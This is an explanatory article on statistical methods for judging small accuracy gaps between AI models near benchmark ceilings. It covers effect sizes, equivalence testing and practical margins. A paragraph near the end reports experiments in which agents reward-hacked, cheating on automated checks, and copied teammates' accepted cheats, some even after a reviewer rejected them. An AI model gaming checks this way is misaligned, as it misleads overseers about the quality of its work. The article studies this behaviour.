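| Relative error reduction | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohen's h | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Ratio of discordant questions | 1.5 | none (division by zero) | 1.11 |
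| Cohen's g | 0.10, "small" | 0.50, "large" | 0.03, "negligible" |

A simple identity connects the measures:

absolute difference = 2 × g × share of discordant questions

In the original example this is 2 × 0.10 × 1%, and when B makes no new errors it is 2 × 0.50 × 0.2%. Both equal 0.2 points. So g measures how one-sided the disagreements are, but not how often they happen. A single discordant question gives a g of 0.5 on a benchmark of any length.

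In real data that Williams analyzes, a graph neural network and a language model each had to pick which of two sentences mixing Danish and English a bilingual person had really produced. On 1,000 such pairs, the graph network alone was right on 198 and the language model alone on 159. The graph network's lead is 3.9 points, with a g of 0.055, which barely counts as small. B's lead over A is about a twentieth of that in points, yet its g is nearly twice as large, because A and B disagree on 1% of questions, while the graph network and the language model disagree on 36%. Cohen's h, by contrast, is larger for the sentence test (0.09) than for A and B (0.015).

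The overlap may still matter to a buyer. If B makes no new errors, replacing A with B does no harm on these questions. In the original example, 200 tasks that A handled correctly would start to fail, and somebody may have built a process around them. The counts 300 and 200 show this directly, so g adds little.

Cohen's d, the most familiar of these measures, has the further weakness that it depends on how test items are grouped. For paired data, d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and Cohen's thresholds for small, medium and large effects are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For A and B, compared question by question, d is 0.002/0.1, or 0.02. The toolkit by Zhu and colleagues lets users group test items into units and score each unit. Zhu and colleagues used units of 15 sentences to compare translation systems, and they note that the size of the unit changes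 d. If a tester split the 50,000 questions at random into 500 units of 100, with the models' answers unchanged, the standard deviation would shrink tenfold and d would rise to about 0.2, a small effect. With 20 units of 2,500 questions, d would be about 1, well above the threshold for a large effect.

Cohen proposed the labels "small", "medium" and "large" for behavioural research, as a fallback when researchers had no better basis for judging the size of an effect. The labels don't account for the consequences of an error, and they contradict one another near the ceiling, so benchmark reports are better without them.

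### Absolute and relative figures together

A relative figure is incomplete without the starting number of errors. On the 50,000 questions, "10% fewer errors" can mean a drop from 10 errors to 9 (0.002 points), from 1,000 to 900 (0.2 points), or from 25,000 to 22,500 (5 points). An absolute figure doesn't show the relative change, since the same 0.2 points can be a tenth of a model's errors or two-thirds of them.

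Medical researchers have long faced this problem because many treatments lower a risk that is already low. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effect sizes for yes-or-no outcomes. A model's answer is also a yes-or-no outcome when it is scored as right or wrong.

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, Cochrane, 2011) reviews the evidence on how these formats affect readers. In its example, 10% of untreated people break a hip over three years, compared with 5% of people who take an osteoporosis drug every day. This result can be reported as a 50% reduction in risk, a reduction of 5 percentage points, or one fracture prevented for every 20 people who take the drug. Doctors call the last figure the number needed to treat. The equivalent for benchmarks is "one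 more right answer per 500 questions".

The review covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons, in which health professionals or members of the public saw the same information in different formats. It reports standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the standard deviation. In this table, a positive number means a stronger response to the format named first, and the 95% intervals are in brackets.

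| Formats | How well readers understood it | How large the benefit seemed | How persuasive it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

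Relative figures were more persuasive than absolute ones, but there was no sign that readers understood them better. If responses follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations means that the average reader of the relative version was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who read the absolute version. The interval for understanding is wide, so relative figures could still be moderately easier or harder to understand.

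The review found no overall difference between health professionals and the public, which suggests that expertise gives little protection. But the Cochrane reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate, none of the studies involved policy makers, and none of the comparisons measured what people went on to do. The readers were also judging treatments, not software, so it is only a reasonable guess that "10% fewer errors" sways a person choosing between A and B in the same way.

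The results are also evidence against using "one more right answer per 500 questions" as the headline, because readers understood the equivalent medical format, the number needed to treat, less well than either of the other formats. Error counts have some indirect support from studies of diagnostic and screening tests, in which people understood frequencies such as "100 of 1,000 people" better than percentages, with a difference of 0.69 (0.45 to 0.93).

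Akl and colleagues also object on logical grounds that relative figures alone prevent a fair comparison of benefits and harms. Suppose B's 900 errors include ten dangerous answers and A's 1,000 include five. In relative terms, B has 10% fewer errors and 100% more dangerous ones. In absolute terms, it makes 100 fewer errors and gives five more dangerous answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a dangerous answer does, and readers need the counts to weigh that harm against the errors avoided.

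A relative figure needs an interval as much as an absolute one does. For two models on the same questions, the usual approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio of their error counts, whose standard error is

√((b + c) / (errors of A × errors of B))

where b and c are the two discordant counts. For A and B this is √(500/900,000), or 0.024, which puts the relative error reduction between 6% and 14%. On 500 questions with the same proportions, the error counts would be 10 and 9, and the reduction would still be 10%. Its interval, however, would run from 43% fewer errors to 43% more. Mistakes in the answer key can distort the figure further, since they add false errors to both models' totals.

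### A reporting form

The form below is filled in for A and B. It uses a margin of half a point, for a buyer who would not switch models for a smaller difference.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | 50,000, each answered once by both models |
| Accuracy | A 98.0%, B 98.2% |
| Errors | A 1,000, B 900 |
| Both right | 48,800 |
| Only A right | 200 |
| Only B right | 300 |
| Both wrong | 700 |
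| Absolute difference | B ahead by 0.20 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.29) |
| Relative error reduction | 10% (95% interval 6% to 14%) |
| Practical margin | 0.5 points, fixed before the test |

A reader can use the four counts in the middle to compute every other row except the margin, as well as the odds ratios, Cohen's measures and McNemar's test. The remaining rows save readers the arithmetic and put the absolute and relative figures side by side.

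The last three rows show this buyer that B is almost certainly better, but that even the top of the interval, 0.29 points, is well short of the margin. The company in the earlier example that reads ten million forms a day would enter a much smaller margin in the last row and could reach the opposite decision from the same test. The margin depends on how much harm errors do to the user, so a developer who publishes scores for everybody can fill in the other rows but has to leave the margin to each buyer.

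If the questions come in groups, the form should include the number of groups and an interval that accounts for the grouping. If the models answer each question several times, the form should give average scores per question instead of the four counts, because a question is no longer simply right or wrong. The form should also specify whether the interval applies to similar questions in general, as it does here, or only to the 50,000 in the set.

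### Miller's tables

Miller proposes two tables for reporting benchmark results. The main table gives the number of questions, the number of groups if questions are related, and each model's score with its standard error in brackets underneath. A supplementary table compares pairs of models and gives the difference in their scores, its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores.

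Miller illustrates the use of the second table with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and trails by 3.1 points on the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval and by 2.7 points on the multilingual MGSM. Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks, but the intervals for both wins include zero. The interval for Galleon's lead on MATH runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the smallest of the three gaps is the only one distinguishable from noise.

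For A and B, Miller's second table would give a difference of 0.2 points, a standard error of 0.045, an interval of 0.11 to 0.29, and a correlation of 0.73. These figures hold most of the information in the form, more compactly. Given the exact accuracies, a reader can, with some work, calculate from the correlation that there were about 500 discordant questions. The correlation also works for fractional scores and repeated answers, where the four counts don't, so Miller's format suits more kinds of test.

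The format works less well near the ceiling, mainly because of rounding. Miller's example tables print one decimal place, which is enough for scores of 65% or 85%. At that precision, though, the standard error of B's lead would appear as 0.0%. Scores of "98.0%" and "98.2%" would be consistent with 975 to 1,025 errors for A and 875 to 925 for B, so the relative error reduction could be anywhere between 5% and 15%. Printing the error counts solves this problem. Miller's tables also have no relative figure and no margin.

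### What researchers report, and what official guidance asks for

Most researchers report much less than either format includes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a team of 29 experts to code 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. The papers were selected from 46,114 published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% of the 445, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

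That share is somewhat approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Difficult scoring is seldom the reason for the missing statistics, since 81.3% of the papers used exact matching for at least some of their tasks. An exact match is either right or wrong, so the researchers could have filled in a table of four counts from data they already had.

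Only a minority of researchers run significance tests, and those who do often don't report the size of the difference. Zhu and colleagues observed in 2020 that most experimental papers on language processing that tested for significance reported only the p-value. They ask authors to add the name of the test, the significance threshold, an effect size, the sample size and the power. Williams, who recently reviewed five papers for a top machine-learning conference, found only one with a satisfactory comparison of models. Five papers is a small sample, but the finding is consistent with the larger survey.

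Conference rules may be part of the reason. Williams points out that medicine and psychology have reporting guidelines that authors must follow when they submit papers. The closest equivalent in machine learning is the NeurIPS checklist. Its item on statistical significance is mainly about error bars for each method, which don't account for pairing. Bean and colleagues propose a checklist with a similar emphasis, on which authors report the sample size, a justification of the statistical power, and uncertainty estimates for all main scores. An author could satisfy all these items without stating how many errors the better model removes or how large a gap would matter.

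Official guidance on the subject is new. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft in January 2026 and described it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary and are meant for developers, buyers and outside testers. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The comment period closed on March 31, and in July the international guide by NAAIMES still referred readers to the draft.

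NIST's February report on evaluation statistics focuses on uncertainty. It recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions, and it states that no single formula suits every evaluation. One approach it demonstrates is the generalized linear mixed model, which it applies to 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. This approach estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. It can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions.

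They also change the scale of the reported gap. The usual version for right-or-wrong answers compares the odds that A and B answer the same question correctly, and it would put B's odds at about 1.5 times A's. That is a legitimate estimate of ability, but a reader who sees it without the accuracies could easily picture a gap much larger than 0.2 points.

The NAAIMES guide is the network's first on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide does not cover how to interpret results, but it recommends that evaluators decide the purpose of a test before running it and state that purpose in their report. A practical margin would fit naturally in that statement.

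The fairness protocol *Qistas* has a stricter rule than any of these. It requires an effect size with every statement about significance, and the smallest effect the test could have detected with every finding of "no evidence". The second requirement would help when a short benchmark fails to separate two strong models, because readers could see whether the test had any real chance of doing so. For McNemar's test, however, the required effect size is the ratio of discordant questions. A report on A and B could therefore follow the rule by giving p = 0.00001 and a ratio of 1.5, and readers would still not know that the two models agree on 99% of the questions.

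## How large must a difference be before it matters?

A difference matters if it exceeds the practical margin, the largest gap that somebody would disregard for a stated purpose. Somebody has to choose that margin, because the 50,000 answers can at most show whether B's lead over A is larger or smaller than it. The lead is too small to matter at a margin of 0.5 points and large enough to matter at 0.1, but the data are inconclusive at 0.2.

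Several fields arrived at this idea independently. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* quotes a list of names for it, including "indifference zone" and "good-enough belt".

### Testing for equivalence

People who want to show that two things are equally good often run an ordinary significance test and treat a large p-value as proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the conclusion was based only on a non-significant result.

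An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least the margin, and the tester needs evidence against it. If D is B's measured lead, SE its standard error and m the margin, the tester calculates

z₁ = (m − D) / SE and z₂ = (m + D) / SE

A large z₁ is evidence that B is not ahead by m or more, and a large z₂ is evidence that A is not. If both exceed 1.645, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time, the tester declares the models equivalent. Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests", or TOST. With a margin of 0.5 points, z₁ is 6.7 and z₂ is 15.7 for A and B.

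A tester can reach the same verdict by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test carries a 5% risk of error, and these risks don't add up because the true difference can't lie beyond both limits at once. The 90% interval for B's lead runs from 0.13 to 0.27 points, so A and B are equivalent at a margin of 0.5 points, even though p is about 0.00001 in McNemar's test.

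Lakens notes that a researcher who tests for both difference and equivalence can find two models significantly different, equivalent, both, or neither. Here the result is both, and equivalence can be the more robust finding. If related questions tripled the standard error, as on the reading benchmark DROP, B's lead would no longer be significant, but its 90% interval of −0.02 to 0.42 points would still lie within half a point of zero.

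### Equivalent, different or undecided

Bayesian statisticians answer the same question with probabilities. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes which differences are plausible before the test, and update it with the results to get a posterior distribution for the true difference. The range from −m to m, where m is the margin, is called the region of practical equivalence. The share of the posterior inside this region is the probability that the models are practically equivalent, and the share on each side is the probability that the corresponding model is better by more than the margin.

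Williams recommends that the tester give a verdict if one of the three probabilities reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and otherwise report that the data are inconclusive. If all differences are equally likely under the prior, the posterior for B's lead is nearly a bell curve centred on 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.045.

| Margin (points) | Probability that A and B are within the margin | Probability that B leads by more | Verdict |
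|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | B is better in practice |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | Undecided |
| 0.25 | 87% | 13% | Undecided |
| 0.3 | 99% | 1% | Equivalent |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | Equivalent |

For A and B, the Bayesian verdict changes at margins of 0.13 and 0.27 points. These are the two ends of the 90% interval, so the two methods agree. They can disagree when the measured lead is close to zero, because the posterior then extends past both ends of the region of practical equivalence. For example, with a lead of zero and a margin of 1.8 standard errors, the 90% interval gives "equivalent", but the Bayesian verdict is "undecided" because the probability of practical equivalence is only 93%.

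The 0.95 threshold reflects a judgment about how bad a wrong verdict would be. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, derive it by assuming that a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as no verdict, so a verdict is worth giving only when the chance of error is below one in 20. Someone who could easily undo a wrong choice of model might settle for 0.80.

More questions would narrow the undecided range but never eliminate it. If B's true lead were exactly 0.2 points, no test could show that it was above or below a 0.2-point margin. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) describe this limit for human ratings of machine translation in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*. In five of the ten language pairs they list, the median difference between two systems was less than 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the smallest difference the ratings could reliably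 detect ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points. They write that a test would ideally be sensitive enough that any difference it misses is too small to matter. Since arbitrarily small differences need arbitrarily large budgets, some will remain unknown.

### How often the two kinds of test disagree

Benavoli and colleagues compared every pair of five classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on 54 data sets, for a total of 540 comparisons. They treated accuracies within 1 percentage point of each other as practically equivalent.

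| Ordinary test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

In 57 of the 199 significant comparisons (about 29%), the data did not show a difference of more than a point. On a hepatitis data set, for example, one classifier led another by an average of 0.2 points. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 repeated measurements and a significant 0.048 with all 100, yet the probability that the two classifiers were practically equivalent was 1. The clearest case is a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. Their difference across all 54 data sets combined was significant, with p below 0.001, but the probability of practical equivalence was also 1.

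Non-significant results were even less informative. Two pairs of classifiers had p-values of 0.65 and 0.46 over all the data sets, so neither difference was significant in an ordinary test. But the probability of equivalence was 0.96 for the first pair and 0.004 for the second.

The same patterns appear among language models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a model and a compressed copy. The copy stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. At a margin of 2 points, 121 copies were equivalent to their originals and 390 were significantly different, with 11 copies in both groups. For the other 1,207 (71%), the tests were too small to support either conclusion.

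Whether two scores count as equivalent depends on the margin chosen. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models did significantly better in one language than in the other by McNemar's test, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, so the paper calls the scores "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A 10-point margin may be sensible for puzzles on which scores vary widely, but near the ceiling it would make a model with 98% accuracy equivalent to one with 89%.

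### Replacing a model with a cheaper one

A buyer considering a switch from B to a cheaper A only has to rule out that A is worse by more than the margin. A non-inferiority test checks this. Unlike an equivalence test, it allows A to be better by any amount. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the test for candidates that are simpler, cheaper or easier to interpret than the model in use. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the tester rejects it if the worst value in the confidence interval is still within the margin.

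A is worse than B by at most 0.27 points, the upper end of the 90% interval. A is therefore non-inferior to B at a margin of 0.5 points, but the test does not establish non-inferiority at 0.25. A model can be significantly worse than another and still be an acceptable replacement.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) applied the non-inferiority test to models that write code on a laptop. The usual advice is that a large, heavily compressed model beats a smaller one stored more precisely. On 542 programming tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) solved 366, and a more heavily compressed one with 7 billion solved 363. The smaller model led by 0.55 points, with a 90% interval from −2.40 to 3.51, so it was non-inferior at a margin of 3 points. An ordinary test (p = 0.84) would have shown only that neither model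 was demonstrably better. The larger model used about twice as much energy per solved task, or 1.7 to 1.8 times as much when Patodiya counted the power of the whole laptop.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a method as an efficiency gain only if it is non-inferior and a confidence interval shows that it uses less of some resource, such as computing time or human reviews. If it also uses more of another resource or makes more errors of some kind, the paper calls it a trade-off.

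Small losses can add up over repeated replacements. If a buyer switches four times, each time to a cheaper model that is just under 0.5 points worse than the one before, accuracy falls from 98.2% to about 96.2% and the number of errors more than doubles, even though each switch passed its test. Comparing every candidate with the original model avoids this.

### What medicine does

Doctors call the smallest change that patients care about the minimal clinically important difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) puts it at 9 millimetres for lower back pain, which patients rate by marking a line 100 millimetres long. At that point patients report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal". In the paper's invented trial with 664 patients, a meditation course reduces pain by 1.9 millimetres more than a waiting list does. The difference is not significant (p =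 0.10), and an equivalence test shows that it is smaller than 9 millimetres. With far more patients, the same difference would be statistically significant but still too small for a patient to feel.

The 9 millimetres are easier to defend than a round number because they come from the people affected. An equivalent for language models would be the smallest change in accuracy that users notice. Somebody who asks 20 questions a day would get one more right answer from B than from A every 25 days, and would hardly notice. But users often can't tell that an answer is wrong, whereas patients are the best judges of their own pain, so a margin based on what users notice would be too large wherever unnoticed errors do harm.

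Medical margins are often wide for a nearly perfect model. Lakens notes that regulators often set the margins in drug development and may treat differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which tests whether an AI system is equally accurate for different groups, compares its own margin with that of CAP-IT, a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia. The trial's margin was 8 points, and it found a difference of 0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The AI study used a margin of 2 points and a stricter 99% interval. Even that margin is as large as the gap between A and a perfect score.

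### Default margins near the ceiling

Researchers without a natural margin often use a fraction of the standard deviation, but the fraction varies. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions a common rule of half a standard deviation, or 0.44 points on its five-point rating scale, but uses a stricter margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference between its two systems was 0.002 to 0.229, which is within that margin, so they counted as equivalent even though the interval excludes zero. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

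Rules that set the threshold at half or a fifth of a standard deviation give absurd results for right-or-wrong answers near the ceiling. A single answer by A has a standard deviation of 14 points, so the thresholds are 7 and 2.8 points. Under either rule, A would be equivalent to a model that never makes a mistake.

Williams gives two stricter defaults, which lead to opposite conclusions about A and B. The first is for real-valued losses, such as a model's error in predicting a price, and sets the margin at a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences between the two models. Applied to right-or-wrong answers, this margin would be about 1 point here, which is more than half of B's remaining errors, and A and B would be equivalent. The second is for right-or-wrong answers. It uses the share of discordant questions that one model wins and treats 0.45 to 0.55 as equivalent. B won 60%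 of the discordant questions, and the probability that its true share is above 0.55 is about 99%, so by this default B is practically better.

The two defaults conflict because the models rarely disagree. If d is the share of discordant questions, the standard deviation of the differences is about √d, so the first default allows a gap of 0.1 × √d. The second, winning 55% of the discordant questions, gives a gap of 0.1 × d. When d is 1%, these margins are 1 point and 0.1 points. In Williams's test with sentences that mix Danish and English, the two models disagreed on 36% of the questions, so the margins would be 6 and 3.6 points. The ratio between the margins is about 1/√d, which grows as the models disagree less.

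Near the ceiling, a threshold on the accuracy gap and a threshold on the share of discordant questions each have a flaw. If two models disagree on 1% of questions, their scores can differ by at most 1 point, so a test with a 1-point margin would almost never find a difference. The share of discordant questions that one model wins, like Cohen's g, ignores how rarely the models disagree. If A and B disagreed on only 50 of 50,000 questions and B won nearly all of them, B would count as practically better with a lead of less than 0.1 points.

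For a quantity that people can interpret, such as accuracy, Williams suggests setting the margin from knowledge of the problem, and gives 1 point as an example. Williams does not present the standard-deviation rule as a substitute for that knowledge.

### Points or a share of the errors

Benavoli and colleagues also use 1 point, and remark that other fields may need a different value. The same field may also need different values at different accuracies. Williams remarks that a 1-point gain matters more at 95% accuracy than at 75%, which suggests defining the margin as a share of the remaining errors. A margin of 10% of A's errors would be 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for a model at 75% accuracy.

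The smallest difference that matters can be set in percentage points or relative to the current error rate, depending on how the results will be used. Points suit a buyer who pays a clerk to fix each mistake, because a 1-point gain saves ten corrections per 1,000 tasks whether the model was right 75% or 95% of the time. A relative margin suits a buyer who cares about the proportional drop in errors, such as a team that wants to halve its number of complaints. It also suits a researcher who compares models on many benchmarks of different difficulty and has no particular use in mind.

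Fixed and relative margins both become awkward as accuracy rises. A fixed margin eventually exceeds the errors that remain. If a model must lead by more than half a point to count as practically better, no model could qualify against one that is right 99.5% of the time. A relative margin shrinks along with the errors, so testers need more and more questions to detect a difference that small.

### How many questions a margin needs

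To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good models are equivalent, a tester needs

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²

questions. If the models disagree on 1% of questions, as A and B do, this comes to about 860 questions for a margin of 1 point, 3,400 for 0.5, 21,400 for 0.2 and 86,000 for 0.1. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Now suppose that both models make a tenth as many errors and disagree a tenth as often. A fixed margin of 0.2 points would need only 2,100 questions, but a margin of 10% of the errors would need 214,000.

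These figures assume that the models are exactly equal. Singh points out that the number of questions needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. If B is truly 0.2 points ahead, showing that the lead is below 0.5 points takes about 6,900 questions.

Singh publishes such figures for 11 benchmarks, based on how often compressed models disagree with their originals. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions it needs. At a margin of 2 points, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, needs 2,164 questions, while GPQA, a harder science test, needs only 749, because the models disagree on about 14% of MMLU questions and 5% of GPQA questions. These counts are too low, however, because Singh's formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28. The smaller value would be correct if only one of the two one-sided tests could fail, but either can fail when the models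 are equal, so the chance of passing both is about 60% instead of the intended 80%. Lakens's formula, given above, raises the counts by nearly 40%, to about 3,000 and 1,040.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin could use the smallest difference that their sample can reliably rule out. For A and B that would be 1.3 points on 500 questions and 0.13 points on 50,000. This is an honest way to report what a study could have found, but a buyer should not use it, because the margin would then depend on the tester's budget.

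### Are margins arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that nobody can prove a margin right. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) explains that an equivalence test limits the risk of a false claim of equivalence only relative to the chosen margin, so the guarantee is of little use if the margin is hard to defend.

The more practical danger is that somebody picks the margin after seeing the results. Using correct tests on the same data, A's developer could choose 0.3 points and claim that the models are equivalent, while B's developer could choose 0.1 and claim that B is better in practice. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses researchers who merely failed to set a margin in advance, and notes that choosing one is among the hardest steps even beforehand.

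Vague claims are more common than manipulated margins. Singh examined 16 published statements that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none gave a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a number that was a result of the test. In Singh's audit, the number of claims that rested on too few questions depended on the margin. It was one at a uniform margin of 2 points, and five when Singh used each source's largest reported difference as its margin. Singh later withdrew the second analysis because a measured difference does not establish how large a difference is acceptable.

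Researchers who set no margin still make a choice, because an ordinary significance test in effect uses a margin of zero. Any real lead then counts, a standard few buyers would defend. Lakens sensibly advises researchers to fix the margin before collecting data and to state it in the abstract whenever they claim equivalence there. This makes the choice visible and hard to tailor to the results, but it doesn't make the margin a good one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance for eight models at the ceiling, because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points behind. That gap shows that 5 points is comparatively small, but not that it is harmless to users.

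Testers can also report the verdict at several margins, so readers can judge how much it depends on the choice. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of model designs by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Five pairs were equivalent at the strictest margin, and all ten were at the two wider ones. Patodiya acknowledges choosing the 3-point margin after seeing the data and reports that the main verdicts on compression stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a narrow range.

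The most useful figure is the margin at which the verdict changes. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points beforehand and also reports the smallest margin at which each pair of systems would be equivalent. One pair was equivalent at 5 points, another would have needed a margin of 7, and a third 12. B is better than A in practice for anybody whose margin is below 0.13 points, and the two are equivalent for anybody whose margin is above 0.27. Only buyers with a margin in between need more test questions to decide.

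## When does a gap of a fraction of a point matter in use?

A gap of 0.2 points can matter a lot when a company sends a model millions of queries, when a task takes many steps in a row, or when a single error does serious damage. It may make no difference where people hardly react to a slightly better answer.

### Volume

For the company that reads ten million forms a day, B saves 20,000 corrections a day (95% interval about 11,000 to 29,000). But B still gets 180,000 forms wrong, against 200,000 for A, so the company would need nine clerks for every ten it needs now. Volume also multiplies any extra price per query, so whether the saved corrections are worthwhile depends on the total added cost.

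High volume makes it easy for the company to check the gap on its own work, which may not resemble the benchmark. It can run both models on the same 19,600 forms, enough to detect a true gap of 0.2 points 80% of the time, and use software to find the forms on which the outputs differ. If the models perform on these forms as they do on the benchmark, exactly one model will be right on about 196 of them, and both will be wrong in different ways on at most 274, so clerks will have to read fewer than 500.

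### Long chains of steps

Some tasks succeed only if every step does. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Steps | A (98.0% per step) | B (98.2%) | 99.0% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 83% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 40% | 61% | 95% |
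| 100 | 13% | 16% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 61% |

Over 100 steps, the gap between 99.0% and 99.9% accuracy per step grows from 0.9 points to more than 50. B's lead over A grows much less. It is 1.7 points at 10 steps, 3.9 at 50 and 3.0 at 100, and it never reaches 4 points because both models nearly always fail in longer chains. The difference comes from the relative reduction in errors. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693, while that number is 34 for A and 38 for B, an increase of about 11%.

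Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a similar result for text that a model writes token by token. If every token has at least a probability ε of an error that spoils the whole output, however well the output has gone so far, then the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). For ε = 1% and 100 tokens, this limit is again 37%. The theorem shows that the limit falls exponentially with length, but Majumdar does not measure ε for any actual model, so we don't know how fast it falls in practice.

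### When errors are not independent

The formula pⁿ assumes that per-step accuracy is the same on every task. In practice p is usually an average over easy and hard tasks, so pⁿ underestimates the share of tasks completed. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on nine tasks out of ten and 90.9% on the tenth. The average is 99.0%, but the agent completes 81% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% given by pⁿ, because most of its errors fall in the hard tasks, which almost always fail.

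Errors can also cause further errors. This makes no difference in an all-or-nothing chain, where the first error already spoils the task, but it matters when agents work side by side. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models, and the agents could see what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

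In such a team, a tiny difference in how often agents cheat unprompted could determine whether any agent cheats for the others to copy. If each of 256 agents independently had a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, at least one would do so in 92% of teams. At a 0.1% chance, at least one would do so in 23% of teams.

Checking output during generation counteracts the compounding of errors. Majumdar proves that decay slows if an ideal checker inspects the output as it grows and repairs mistakes. This suits code, where a mistake mostly affects the lines around it, better than a poem, whose quality depends on the whole. To illustrate this, Majumdar measured how strongly 32 token positions depend on one another in five datasets. The dependence was mostly local in code and school mathematics, but weaker and spread throughout in news summaries and stories. These results are only modest support because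 the measure is a proxy for the quantity in the theorems, which holds the rest of the text fixed.

Checking each step can help much more than using a better model. If a check after each step repaired nine out of ten errors, A would complete 82% of 100-step tasks, while B without the check would complete 16%. Adding the check to both models would shrink B's lead from 3.0 points to 1.7.

### The same accuracy, different reliability

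Two models with equal accuracy can also fail in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four questions from safety-critical engineering: whether a system behaves the same way in repeated runs, whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. Across 14 models on two agent benchmarks, the study found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

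Consistency is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose one model always fails on the same 2% of tasks, and another fails at random on 2% of attempts. Both are 98% accurate, but over eight attempts at every task, the consistent model solves 98% of the tasks every time and the erratic one only 85%. A company can learn which tasks the consistent model fails and give them to a person. But if someone can tell when an attempt has failed, the erratic model is better, because retrying failed attempts once reduces its failure rate to 0.04%.

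### Errors that outweigh thousands of successes

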